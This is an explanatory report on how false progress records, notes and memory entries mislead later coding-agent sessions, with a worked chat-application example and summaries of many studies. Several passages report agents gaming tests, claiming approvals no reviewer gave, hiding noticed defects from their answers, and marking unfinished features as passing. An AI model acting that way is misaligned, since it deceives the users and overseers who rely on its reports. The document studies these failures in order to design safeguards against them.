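The agent needs a way to change the specification without doing so on its own authority:

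1. The agent proposes new wording and leaves the current text in place.
2. It gives its reason and the evidence.
3. The user, or someone the user has chosen, approves or rejects the proposal.
4. The harness records the decision, saves any new version and keeps the old one.

Suppose the user moves conversations more than a year old into an archive that the server can't search. The second step for the search feature, "Type a word from an old conversation", may now fail. The agent could file this request:

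```json
{
  "feature": "Search past conversations",
  "current_text": "Type a word from an old conversation",
  "proposed_text": "Type a word from a conversation in the past year",
  "reason": "The server cannot search the archive",
  "evidence": "logs/archive-search-error.txt",
  "decision": "pending"
}
```

Until the user decides, the old wording applies, `passes` stays `false`, and the agent can work on another feature. The user may accept the new wording or decide that the server should search the archive after all.

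Some evidence suggests that agents will use such a procedure. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In Gomez's study, 153 of the 154 defect reports correctly identified the problem, and providing both the policy and the reporting tool had no detectable effect on cost or on the share of problems solved. The prompts also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the results may not be due to the tool alone.

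Without such a channel, agents often did not report defects they had noticed. Across all of Gomez's conditions, a monitor found that agents expressed concerns about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but they mentioned a problem in their submitted answers in only 213. A harness can also prompt agents to disclose their decisions. SatisFix, the method proposed in the paper on specification satisficing, interrupts an agent just before it writes code and prompts it to report where it has decided that a requirement could be met differently, so the agent can report a choice without regarding it as a mistake.

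Keeping the old text makes it easier to find the cause of a later failure. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) recommends creating a new version of a plan instead of editing it during a run, because editing makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from the original plan, the change or both. The paper bases this on an informal reading of developers' bug reports and discussions from 70 projects. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) gives a small working example, a number-guessing game. A person wrote a change request, a model applied it to the saved specification without changing the rest, and the system recorded the purpose of the change separately.

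The agent should not be able to fill in the `decision` field, because agents in Transluce's sessions claimed approvals that no reviewer had given. Another model could approve minor changes, much as the evaluator in Anthropic's harness agrees to a sprint contract. It would need to see the original request as well as the proposed wording. Otherwise it might approve the one-step search test, which looks reasonable on its own.

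## What a later session does with a false record

In session 15, the agent read that search was passing and built an export button on a page that users can't open. Ordinary logs can't show how much difference the false entry made, because each run has only one record. To measure that, researchers have to give agents the same actual state with different records and compare the results.

### One mistake under four records

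Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, made this comparison by freezing agents partway through a task. They saved each agent's history and an exact copy of the state its actions had produced. They could then edit either one, give both to another model and let it continue, and they could repeat this from the same point as often as they liked.

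Pakhomov and colleagues' first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools to work out which item belongs in each slot and then committing its choice. They took 319 states, each about two-thirds of the way through a task, in which an agent had committed a wrong item and received a receipt for it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every state under four versions of the record, with a limit of 24 steps. The researchers measured recovery as the share of the next three (sometimes two) outstanding slots that held the correct item at the end. A slot with a wrong item counts as outstanding.

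| Record | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| $O$: the original history, including the wrong choice | 50.13% |
| $F$: a falsified history in which the agent chose the correct item and got a receipt for it | 43.70% |
| $N$: the original history plus a note with no information | 50.57% |
| $T$: the original history plus a truthful note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct item | 65.78% |

The grid still held the wrong item in all four cases. The empty note, $N$, shows whether adding a message has an effect of its own, and the experiment detected none. To compare the two informative edits, Pakhomov and colleagues measured each against its own control:

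$$D = (T-N)-(F-O)$$

$$D = (65.78-50.57)-(43.70-50.13) = 15.21+6.43 = 21.64$$

The published value is 21.63, which the paper's summary rounds to 22 points. Calculating from whole percentages gives $(66-51)-(44-50)=21$, which differs only because of rounding. The 95 percent interval for $D$ is 18 to 25 points, and the gap appeared in both models.

Both edits show the agent the correct item, while the original history shows only the wrong one. Agents still did worse with the falsified history, so they weren't simply copying the values they saw. Seeing the right answer apparently doesn't help when the record also indicates that the answer is already in place.

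In the chat application, the falsified history corresponds to the entry "Search past conversations: done and tested." A truthful note might read "Session 12 marked search as passing, but the button isn't connected. Make it call the server's search function." A vaguer warning might help much less. In a follow-up experiment, a note that gave only the correct item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the wrong choice without giving a replacement had no detectable effect, even though agents had tools to find the right item themselves.

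The truthful note mostly repaired the mistake it described and did not make agents more careful in general. Of its 15.2-point benefit, 11.6 points came from the slot it named. In the 47 states where that slot was not scored, $D$ was 1.8 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### True and false receipts

Pakhomov and colleagues also did the reverse, changing the actual state behind a record, in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps that Advani used. An agent worked on a task until it made its first successful change to an app's data, such as creating a draft email, with work still left to do. The researchers then set the receipt and the database independently. The receipt was either the app's own confirmation, such as "Draft created", or an error message stating that the operation had not taken effect and no data had changed. The database either contained the change or was as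 it had been just before the change.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from 65 such points, twice for each combination, for 1,040 runs in total. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reports success | 28.46% | 48.85% |
| Receipt reports failure | 45.38% | 38.46% |

False success receipts did more harm than false failure receipts. When the change was missing, agents with a success receipt completed the task 17 percentage points less often than agents with an accurate failure receipt. When the change was present, a false failure receipt lowered the completion rate by 10 points.

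Some of the harm from false doubt came from repeated work. In 40 of the 65 tasks, the original change had added a row to the database. Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51 percent of its runs after a receipt falsely reported failure, compared with 4 percent after a receipt correctly reported success. A user could end up with two copies of the same draft. Marking every uncertain feature as unfinished can therefore lead to duplicate work. If search worked but its entry still read `false`, a later session might build it again.

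The value of a success receipt depends on whether it is true, and Pakhomov and colleagues express this as an interaction:

$$I = (48.85-38.46)-(28.46-45.38) = 27.31$$

Agents did about equally well after accurate reports of success and accurate reports of failure, differing by only 3.5 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models, for a total of eight. The interaction was clearly positive at the 95 percent level for every model except GPT-4o mini, with estimates from 15 to 62 points. At the stricter 97.5 percent level the researchers had chosen in advance, it was clearly positive for six models.

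The agents did not always rely on the receipts. After a false success receipt, the two original models still repeated the missing request in 53 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent when the change was really there. For Claude Sonnet 5, the false receipt lowered the share of runs with a repeated request from 91 to 55 percent. For GPT-5.5, it made no detectable difference to that share, but the success rate still fell by 26 points, so skipped requests can't explain all the failures.

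### How far these results reach

Pakhomov and colleagues chose the errors and wrote the edits, so their success rates don't measure how often records are wrong in practice. They did count one kind of disagreement that arose without editing. The states for the grid experiment came from 1,350 ordinary runs, and agents declared 1,074 of these finished. In 393 of the 1,074, or 37 percent, the grid held a wrong item that a receipt had confirmed. The receipts correctly showed that the program had saved the item, but not that it was the right one. On AppWorld, by contrast, all 72 successful changes in the unedited runs had actually taken effect.

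The step limit may have distorted the grid results. Agents used all 24 steps in 60 percent of runs with the truthful note and 80 percent of runs with the falsified history, so some of the gap could come from agents running out of steps. The limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because $D$ was already 26 points after six steps, when over 92 percent of the runs with each record were still going.

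Claude Sonnet 5 was also outside the intended difficulty range on AppWorld, with success rates from 16 to 28 percent. The researchers wanted rates between 25 and 75 percent, because an effect is hard to see when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Claude's interaction was smaller than GPT-5.5's, but this doesn't show that Claude is harder to mislead.

The edits differ in more than whether they are true. The truthful note is a message in the user's role at the end of the history, while the falsified entry is one of the agent's own tool calls further back. On AppWorld, only the failure receipt includes an explicit statement of what happened to the data. When the researchers varied both the record and the actual state on AgentCE-Bench, the interaction between the two was just 3.9 points and was clear for only one model. The evidence that false records do harm is therefore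 stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much harm they do.

None of these experiments used a progress file. The agents read long logs of individual actions and receipts, and most continued a history that a different model had begun. A progress file might cover the same work in one sentence, which would give the reader fewer clues that something is wrong. That could make a false entry more convincing, but Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test this.

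### A false belief in a notes file

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied real notes files in *Is this machine playing?* They put coding agents on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Every hour the harness cleared the agent's context and reset the island, so only the agent's own text files carried over. After 30 hours, 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 attempted four set tasks, as did 13 agents with empty notes.

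The notes were useful overall. Agents that had them got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty notes. But when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, two of the agents with notes managed only four blocks, fewer than any agent with empty notes.

One of the weaker builders had wrongly recorded that the command for placing a block could not stack blocks reliably and that throwing them worked better. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief from the agent's files. Over five one-hour trials each, the edited agent built significantly taller towers than an unedited copy.

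This is the closest experimental match to the note about the PDF library. Another agent on the island had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed. It later tried from a greater height, succeeded, and realized that the rock might help it climb. It discovered the error only because it happened to try again. The tower result concerns one agent in a game-like world, but it shows that a false sentence in an agent's own notes can lower its later performance, even when the agent could test the sentence with a single command.

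### When a note conflicts with current information

A later session may also have newer information than its notes contain. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested whether models prefer the newer information. They gave four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) short tasks with three possible answers, in two suites of 150 scenarios each.

In the Benefit suite, a stored note is the only source of the answer. A user might ask the model to book "my usual airline", which only the note identifies. In the Safety suite, the prompt also contains the current answer from an authoritative tool. A calendar might show a meeting in Room B while an old note puts it in Room A. Reliance is the probability that the model's answer $\hat{a}$ matches the outdated value:

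$$\text{reliance} = P(\hat{a}=a_{\text{stale}})$$

| Situation | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit suite: outdated note only | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Safety suite: plain outdated note and current answer | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Safety suite: outdated note at the most misleading level | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The reliance near 1.0 in the Benefit suite is unsurprising, because the models had no other information. It was still harmful, because they guessed correctly about 35 percent of the time without any note and were almost always wrong with an outdated one. A later session is in a similar position when it reads the note about the PDF library.

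In the more informative Safety suite, all but the smallest model ignored a plain outdated note, but the larger models were the most likely to follow one that appeared to be current. To find out which cues mattered, Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 combinations of the note's label, date, source and position. Dating the note later than the current information raised reliance on it by 0.52 and 0.56 for the two larger models, and by 0.26 and 0.15 for the 0.6B and 1.7B models. A difference of one day was enough. The dates may have misled the larger models because those models were good at reading them, and a newer date is usually a good reason to prefer a statement.

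Removing the label that identified the text as notes raised reliance by 0.23 to 0.39, depending on the model, while an official-sounding source raised it by 0.11 to 0.14. Putting the outdated note first made the smallest model more likely to follow it and the two largest less likely.

Dates could cause the same problem in a progress file. When the agent in session 18 tidied the entry about the PDF library, it changed the file's modification date. A harness that dates entries by their last edit would make a guess from 3 March look like a recent finding.

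Hu and Ramachandran tried two ways of presenting the conflict more clearly. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Presentation | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements, unmarked | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Both statements, each with its source and time | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Outdated statement removed | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Source and time information helped every model, but only the two larger ones reached 0.90, the threshold Hu and Ramachandran counted as recovery. Removing the outdated statement worked for models of every size, but it requires knowing which statement is outdated. In a separate test, marking the current statement as authoritative reduced reliance on the outdated one by 0.42 and 0.33 for the larger models and had little or no effect on the smaller ones. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little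 effect and sometimes made results worse.

These models are much smaller than the ones that run long coding projects. The "tool" was only text in the prompt, so no model had to decide whether to check. Turning on reasoning mode did not reduce reliance in the Benefit suite at either of the two model sizes tested. Models also followed the same outdated statement when it appeared as an ordinary document, so the problem isn't specific to memory.

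### Why later sessions rely on the record

An agent may use the record mainly to find the remaining work. It then has no reason to revisit anything marked as finished, and the 2025 harness is designed to work this way. *LEAF* (2026) reports a similar habit in agents that control robots, which rarely restore a completed step that they have accidentally undone.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested the map explanation on AgentCE-Bench. At each starting point, they picked two slots and falsely recorded one, the other or neither as correctly filled. Independently, they repaired one, the other or neither in the grid. They then scored only the remaining slots, whose answers did not appear in any version of the record. Agents did 4.6 points better on these when the claim was about the repaired slot than when it wasn't. Agents also spent more steps on the remaining slots, as expected if an accurate map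 kept them from wasting effort.

This support is modest because nearly all of the 4.6 points came from one of the two slots, usually the later one in the task, and the researchers could not collect all the planned runs. The map explanation also doesn't account for the whole loss in the four-record experiment. An agent that skips a slot marked as done should lose points there, but the falsified history lowered the score by 2.3 points at that slot and 4.1 points at the others. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the larger loss.

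Who wrote the notes could matter if models judge their own work more leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate actions most generously right after producing them, and that this leniency largely disappears for actions by other models or people. A later session falls between these cases, because the same model may have written the notes but the agent reads them from a file.

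Other evidence suggests that this change of presentation should make the agent more critical. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as $5 \times 16 = 96$, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. On math problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 87 percent of cases when it also appeared as a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of the three added forms significantly increased the rejection rate. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely increased it.

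If a progress file works like those memory entries, authorship poorly explains why a fresh session believes it. Authorship may matter more within one long session, where the agent's earlier reasoning is still in context. But the experiment had only 30 problems per setting, many of the models are old, and a model can recalculate a product without checking anything outside its context. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the labels mainly changed whether they pointed it out.

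Whether a model accepts a false note may depend more on the instructions around the note than on who wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that a model adopted a false memory entry only 3.3 percent of the time on problems it had originally solved correctly. When they added a sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70 percent. A harness that presents the progress file as the definitive account of the project could have a similar effect.

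Past mistakes can also lead to new ones, even if the agent doesn't believe a false statement. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns and altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a related fault in small models, which tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed.

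Self-conditioning doesn't explain the results of the four-record experiment well. The falsified history left out an error that the original history showed, so it should have improved performance, but it made performance worse. Self-conditioning should also be weaker across sessions, because a new session doesn't load the full log. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, removing earlier turns reduced the effect in models without reasoning.

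Checking takes effort, and most records are probably accurate enough to be worth using. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had other agents take over. Some successors received only the code, and others also received notes or a log of the earlier work. The notes or log reduced the median number of actions and tool results by 20 to 59 percent, depending on the model and the format. A Qwen successor needed a median of 99 with the code alone and 53 with a written summary, and it solved slightly more tasks with the summary. The successors had instructions to verify the repository before relying on the notes, so the reduction did not depend on blind trust. Rechecking every earlier claim would undo much of the reduction.

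The effort of checking can't be the only reason models follow bad notes, because they also follow them when checking takes no effort. In the Safety suite, the correct answer was already in the prompt. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory associated the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. When a question mentioned Tuesday but asked for the plain total, the agent recognized that the answer was 61 and still gave 122. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an old memory can sway an agent's answer even after the agent has recognized a newer memory. Effort is an especially weak explanation for the agent in session 15, which could have clicked the search button in a few seconds.

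The agent in session 15 also had no visible reason for doubt. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a contradiction makes. Teams of agents wrote claims to a shared memory, and a separate model answered questions using only that memory. When the memory held one uncontradicted false claim, the model repeated it in 97 to 99 percent of tests. The result was almost the same for three small open models and Claude Opus 5, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

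When a true claim appeared alongside the false one, only 15 percent of answers gave the false value alone. The false value appeared, alone or with the true one, in 60 percent of answers from Qwen3.5-9B and 16 percent from Claude Opus 5. All of these tests used one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so other kinds of contradiction may offer less protection.

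The protection also weakened as false claims accumulated. When three or more false claims appeared beside one true claim, the share of answers giving only the false value rose to 42 percent. Repeated claims can look like agreement even when they all have the same origin. An agent that compares the feature list with the progress file in session 15 will find that they agree about search, but both entries are based on the same server query.

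## How an error lasts and spreads over many sessions

In session 15, the false entry about search led to one export button that users can't reach. The entry stays in the feature list, so agents in sessions 16, 17 and 50 will read it too. A wrong entry can persist this long because agents copy it into new summaries, use it as a premise for other entries, or write code that assumes it and then seems to confirm it. If its status is "passed", the harness also gives later agents no reason to test it again.

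### Copying from one summary to the next

When an agent rewrites its notes, it relies mainly on the previous version for past events. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for the persistence of wrong claims through such rewriting. In one run, a small model wrote in its notes that it was in a bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance. The simulation had reported that the model was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. In a single update, the model corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. The wrong room later came back. The model never corrected the claim about the pot, which lasted through several more updates before becoming vague and then disappearing. Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, so it can't show how common the problem is.

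To measure how long one error lasts, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted a false statement in the third turn of simulated conversations and followed it for 12 turns, using two small models. At first it raised the share of replies containing the error by 58 percentage points in one model and 64 in the other. By the end, the increases were only 4 and 7 points. But the error lasted longer in the models' memory, and a direct question could still bring it out. An error that no longer appears in an agent's recent work may therefore still be in its notes.

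The error faded from memory when the model rewrote one shared text after every turn, but persisted when each exchange had its own entry. A feature list is more like the separate entries because nobody rewrites the line about search, so an error in that line won't fade.

Rewriting notes doesn't solve the problem of errors, because it also loses true statements and introduces new errors. In an experiment from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve. It still solved all 19 when it condensed the solutions in one pass. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its score on the same puzzles fell to 52.6 percent by the tenth round. Since the solutions were correct, the drop came from the repeated rewriting.

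### Planted errors in an assistant's memory

The most detailed measurements of how errors persist come from research on dialogue. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that discusses text and photos with a user over many sessions. The assistant writes a record of each turn, merges records on the same subject and retrieves a few of them to answer a question.

The researchers planted two main kinds of error: distortions, which replaced a fact with a plausible wrong value, and omissions, which removed it. They then replayed the rest of the conversation, including every merge, and asked a question that depended on the fact. Replaying a conversation can change a model's answers even when no fact has changed, so they also ran a control in which they only reordered the sentences of the same records.

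| | Distortions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 133 | 130 |
| Still in memory at the end | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answers with the error | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong answers in the control | 2% | 3% |
| Increase in wrong answers | 43 points | 25 points |
| Increase with no other evidence | 68 points | 59 points |
| Increase with other evidence | 10 points | 5 points |

"Other evidence" means another record or an attached photo that still contained the right answer. This evidence prevented most of the harm, but it was already in the assistant's memory. A coding agent usually has to look for such evidence, for example by clicking the search button, so it may benefit less.

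In 97 percent of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the assistant quoted the altered record as its evidence. When it later checked its work without knowing that the answer was wrong, it missed two thirds of the distortions. If every record gives the same wrong value, any check against memory will pass. Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding such errors probably requires a signal from outside the memory.

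The study was small, with 20 conversations and one 30-billion-parameter model that also planted the errors and judged the answers. It tested one error at a time and kept only those that changed the answer when the model read the altered records alone. The 43-point increase therefore shows how much an effective error can change the results. It doesn't predict how often false entries will mislead a coding agent, partly because the study's setting differs from a software project.

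### Rules that produce more rules

Deleting a wrong rule may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction:

1. An agent reads a stored rule and acts on it.
2. The harness saves a log of those actions.
3. An agent later draws lessons from the log and writes a new rule with the same error.

In session 22, an agent follows the note that the PDF library doesn't support Chinese and exports Japanese conversations as plain text as well. The export works. In session 26, an agent reviews the log and writes, "Plain text is the reliable export format for Asian languages." If the user then deletes the note about the library, the newer rule remains, with no mention of the library or the font.

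Wang and colleagues tested what agents should keep in memory. Three open-weight models practiced household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in simulators. Each model went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows average success across the nine combinations of model and simulator. The figure for agents without memory is derived from the published results.

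| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules inferred from past attempts | 49.0% |
| Logs of past attempts and rules | 49.3% |
| Logs only | 53.5% |
| Logs, with fresh advice written for a task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Memory usually helped, despite the paper's title. In all nine combinations, agents that kept only rules did better than agents without memory, but in seven they did worse than agents that kept only logs. A log can also contain mistakes, but it preserves what happened, so an agent can draw a different lesson from it next time.

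In a more direct comparison, agents wrote advice for each task and either discarded it or stored it for later. Discarding it raised success by 3 to 28 points in the four combinations tested. This doesn't prove that errors were being carried from task to task, since stored advice could also distract an agent or not fit the next task.

To check whether errors reproduce, the researchers traced which rules had influenced the logs that newer rules were derived from. They flagged a rule if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. This is consistent with errors reproducing but doesn't establish it. Agents may have retrieved some rules mainly on hard tasks, which could get a harmless rule flagged, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

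Storing rules can help when they are correct. An agent succeeded on 23 percent of 30 AppWorld tasks without rules, 40 percent with correct rules and 20 percent with incorrect ones. On the shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 screen rules before they were stored raised the success rate from 38.7 to 46.0 percent.

Errors can also spread through copied solutions, even without written rules. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents closely imitate stored solutions to similar tasks, including the mistakes, and may then save the result as another example. One agent, which wrote code to answer questions about health records, was right 16.9 percent of the time with a fixed set of 100 examples and 13.0 percent when it also saved everything it produced. When it saved only correct solutions, accuracy rose to 38.9 percent. Those solutions were checked against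 known answers, which most projects don't have.

### Code and tests built on the error

A later agent can check a note against the code, but the code may be based on the same mistake. For example, if the export feature has a special case that exports Chinese conversations as plain text, an agent that doubts the note will find code that appears to support it.

Tests can reinforce this impression. A model that takes a test's expected result from the existing code may record a bug as correct behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that such a test passes and adds to test coverage, so a harness that rewards passing tests and coverage will reward the faulty test. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests after seeing buggy code. On average, 3.84 percent of their tests passed on the buggy version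 and failed on the repaired one, while 2.98 percent did the opposite and exposed the bug. Most tests did neither. A test of the first kind is especially misleading later because it fails when someone fixes the bug, which makes the repair look like the mistake.

Benchmarks that chain coding tasks together show how often agents build on their own defects. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents passed 70.2 percent of stages that followed a passed stage, but only 22.6 percent of those that followed a failed one. Some of this gap could arise because some projects are harder at every stage. But an analysis of the runs found defects from earlier stages in 72.9 percent of the failed later stages, and these defects fully explained the failure in 47.1 percent.

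*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) separates the effect of inherited code more cleanly by giving an agent the same task from two starting points, the developers' code and the agent's own earlier code. In one case, the agent succeeded from the developers' code but failed from its own, where it extended an existing defect instead of repairing it. If the earlier tests still passed, though, the agents' code was as good a starting point as the developers'.

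Inherited defects can affect results more than the choice of model does. On one project in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, working on separate tasks, did much better than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which each had to continue from their own earlier work.

A status of "passed" makes repair even less likely. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents repaired many more of their failures after learning that verification had failed. An agent that reads the entry for search learns instead that verification passed.

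### An illustrative model of accumulating false entries

A calculation shows how false entries could build up. The numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured these rates in real feature lists. Suppose agents mark 8 features as passing in each session, so they finish a list of 200 in 25 sessions. If 5 percent of those entries are false, each session adds an average of $8 \times 0.05 = 0.4$ false entries. In each later session, there is a 10 percent chance that an agent or user will catch and correct any given false entry.

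If $F_k$ is the expected number of false entries after session $k$, then

$$F_{k+1} = 0.9F_k + 0.4$$

Starting from $F_0=0$, this gives

$$F_k = 4(1-0.9^k)$$

The number of false entries rises quickly at first and then levels off at 4, where agents and users catch them as fast as agents add new ones.

| Chance of catching each false entry per session | After 5 sessions | After 10 | After 25 | Long-run level |
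|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the long run, the number of false entries in the notes levels off at the number added per session divided by the chance of catching each one in a given session. Halving the number added would halve this level, while raising the catch rate from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut it to a fifth. An error lasts an average of 10 sessions at a catch rate of 0.1 and 2 sessions at 0.5. *RoMeRL* (2026) derives a similar bound for agent memory. If each update corrects a wrong entry with probability at least $\lambda$, the entry stays wrong for at most $1/\lambda$ updates on average.

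A few false entries can affect many features. If a feature depends on 10 earlier entries, and each has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is

$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

This 40 percent applies to new entries, whose errors nobody has had time to catch. After 25 sessions with a catch rate of 0.1, about 3.7 of the 200 entries are false. A feature that depends on 10 entries picked at random from the whole list then has about a 17 percent chance of depending on a false one.

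### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that old false entries don't cause new ones, which the results from chained coding tasks make doubtful. Suppose that each existing false entry leads to an average of 0.05 more per session. The equation becomes

$$F_{k+1} = (0.9+0.05)F_k+0.4$$

and the long-run level doubles to 8. If each false entry led to 0.1 or more, there would be no upper limit, because the errors would spread at least as fast as agents and users caught them.

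Some errors are also much easier to find than others. Suppose half of the new false entries have a 19 percent chance of being found in each session and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average chance for new entries is still 10 percent, but the expected number of false entries after 25 sessions rises from 3.7 to about 5.5, and the long-run level rises from 4 to about 21. Almost all of those 21 are the hard-to-find kind, so a project could find many of its errors quickly and still accumulate others.

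The 40 percent figure assumes that errors in the 10 entries are independent. If one misunderstanding makes several entries false together, a feature is less likely to depend on any false entry, but a feature that does is more likely to depend on several.

An average can also mislead when errors reinforce one another. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from a store of records and add their answers to it, with nothing deleted. In 220 runs that began with 90 percent false records, false records usually either dominated the store or became relatively rare. Only 3.6 percent of runs ended in a middle range, compared with the 20.6 percent expected if results had been spread evenly. The models were more likely to copy a false answer when more of the retrieved records contained it. A rule that admitted only answers consistent with the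 store made things worse, because it kept out answers that contradicted the false majority.

The stores were artificial, with mostly invented facts and random retrieval, and changing the retrieval method altered the results considerably. The results don't show that a feature list would behave this way. But if it did, an expected value of 3.7 false entries might not describe either the projects that stay mostly accurate or the ones that go badly wrong.

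### Errors that surface by themselves

Some false entries don't last, because later work breaks without the thing they describe. If an agent records that a search function exists when it doesn't, the first feature that calls the function will fail. Whether an error surfaces depends on whether later work uses the broken part and whether the failure is visible.

| False entry | What later work does | What happens |
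|---|---|---|
| "The server's search function is finished", but it doesn't exist | The export feature calls it | The call fails at once |
| "Search done and tested", but the button does nothing | The export feature calls the server directly | The error stays hidden until someone clicks |
| "The PDF library doesn't support Chinese" | Agents avoid Chinese PDFs | The error stays hidden because nobody tries one |
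| "Message times are in UTC", but they are in local time | The export feature labels them as UTC | The file looks normal, but the times can be hours off |
| The agent has deleted a requirement from the list | No feature depends on it | The error stays hidden until a user misses the feature |

An error can also surface late. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, one agent fixed a problem only in the places the tests covered. The code passed two rounds of changes in a row, but the incomplete fix broke code added later. By then, an agent may look for the cause in the latest change.

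An error can stay in the notes even after it causes a visible failure. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, agents rarely acted on evidence that contradicted their beliefs. An agent building an export feature might call a search function that is marked as passing but doesn't exist. When the call fails, the agent might write a new search function inside the export feature and leave the false entry unchanged. The export would then work, and the failure that could have exposed the entry would be gone.

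Correcting the record may not be enough either. Xiao and colleagues repaired their conversations three turns after planting the error. Restoring the memory removed 70.2 percent of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 27.5 percent, and doing both removed 98.3 percent. In a software project, the equivalent would be to correct both the note and whatever agents had built from it. For the PDF library, that means correcting the original note, the later rule about Asian languages, the special case in the export code and any test that expects a text file.

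## Checks at the start of a resumed session

The start of a session is a good time to look for false entries, because the agent is about to build on the record and hasn't yet added anything to it. Developers and researchers have suggested five checks:

1. Start the program and run a smoke test.
2. Repeat the tests for some features marked as passing.
3. Compare the notes with the version history and the files.
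4. Compare the specification with its original version.
5. Treat any other untested statement as a claim, and confirm it before relying on it.

### What each check finds in the chat application

**The smoke test** is already part of the 2025 harness. walkinglabs' *Coding Agent Startup Flow*, a checklist for developers, also includes one and has the agent repair a broken baseline before it picks a new feature. Some start-up routines have no test. For example, the sample opening instruction in Anthropic's advice on scientific projects is only to read the progress file and pick the most important task.

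A smoke test does not check features outside the steps it runs, such as the search button in session 15. It can also miss bugs in the features it does check if the testing tool cannot detect them. According to ZenML, Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert windows through Anthropic's automation tool, and features that used those windows had more bugs. A repeat test with the same tool would miss the same bugs.

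**Repeating earlier tests** covers more of the program. *coding_prompt.template.md* (Swanson, 2026), a prompt for long-running coding agents, requires the agent to retest one or two of the application's central features that are marked as passing. A tool supplies up to three passing features at random. If the agent finds a fault, it must immediately set `passes` back to `false` and fix the fault before starting anything new.

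These instructions don't fit together well, because three random features are unlikely to be the central ones. To save tokens, the prompt also forbids the agent from fetching the whole feature list. An agent about to build "Export search results" would see the entry for search only if the tool happened to return it. In that case, the agent would click the search button, as the first step requires, and discover the fault.

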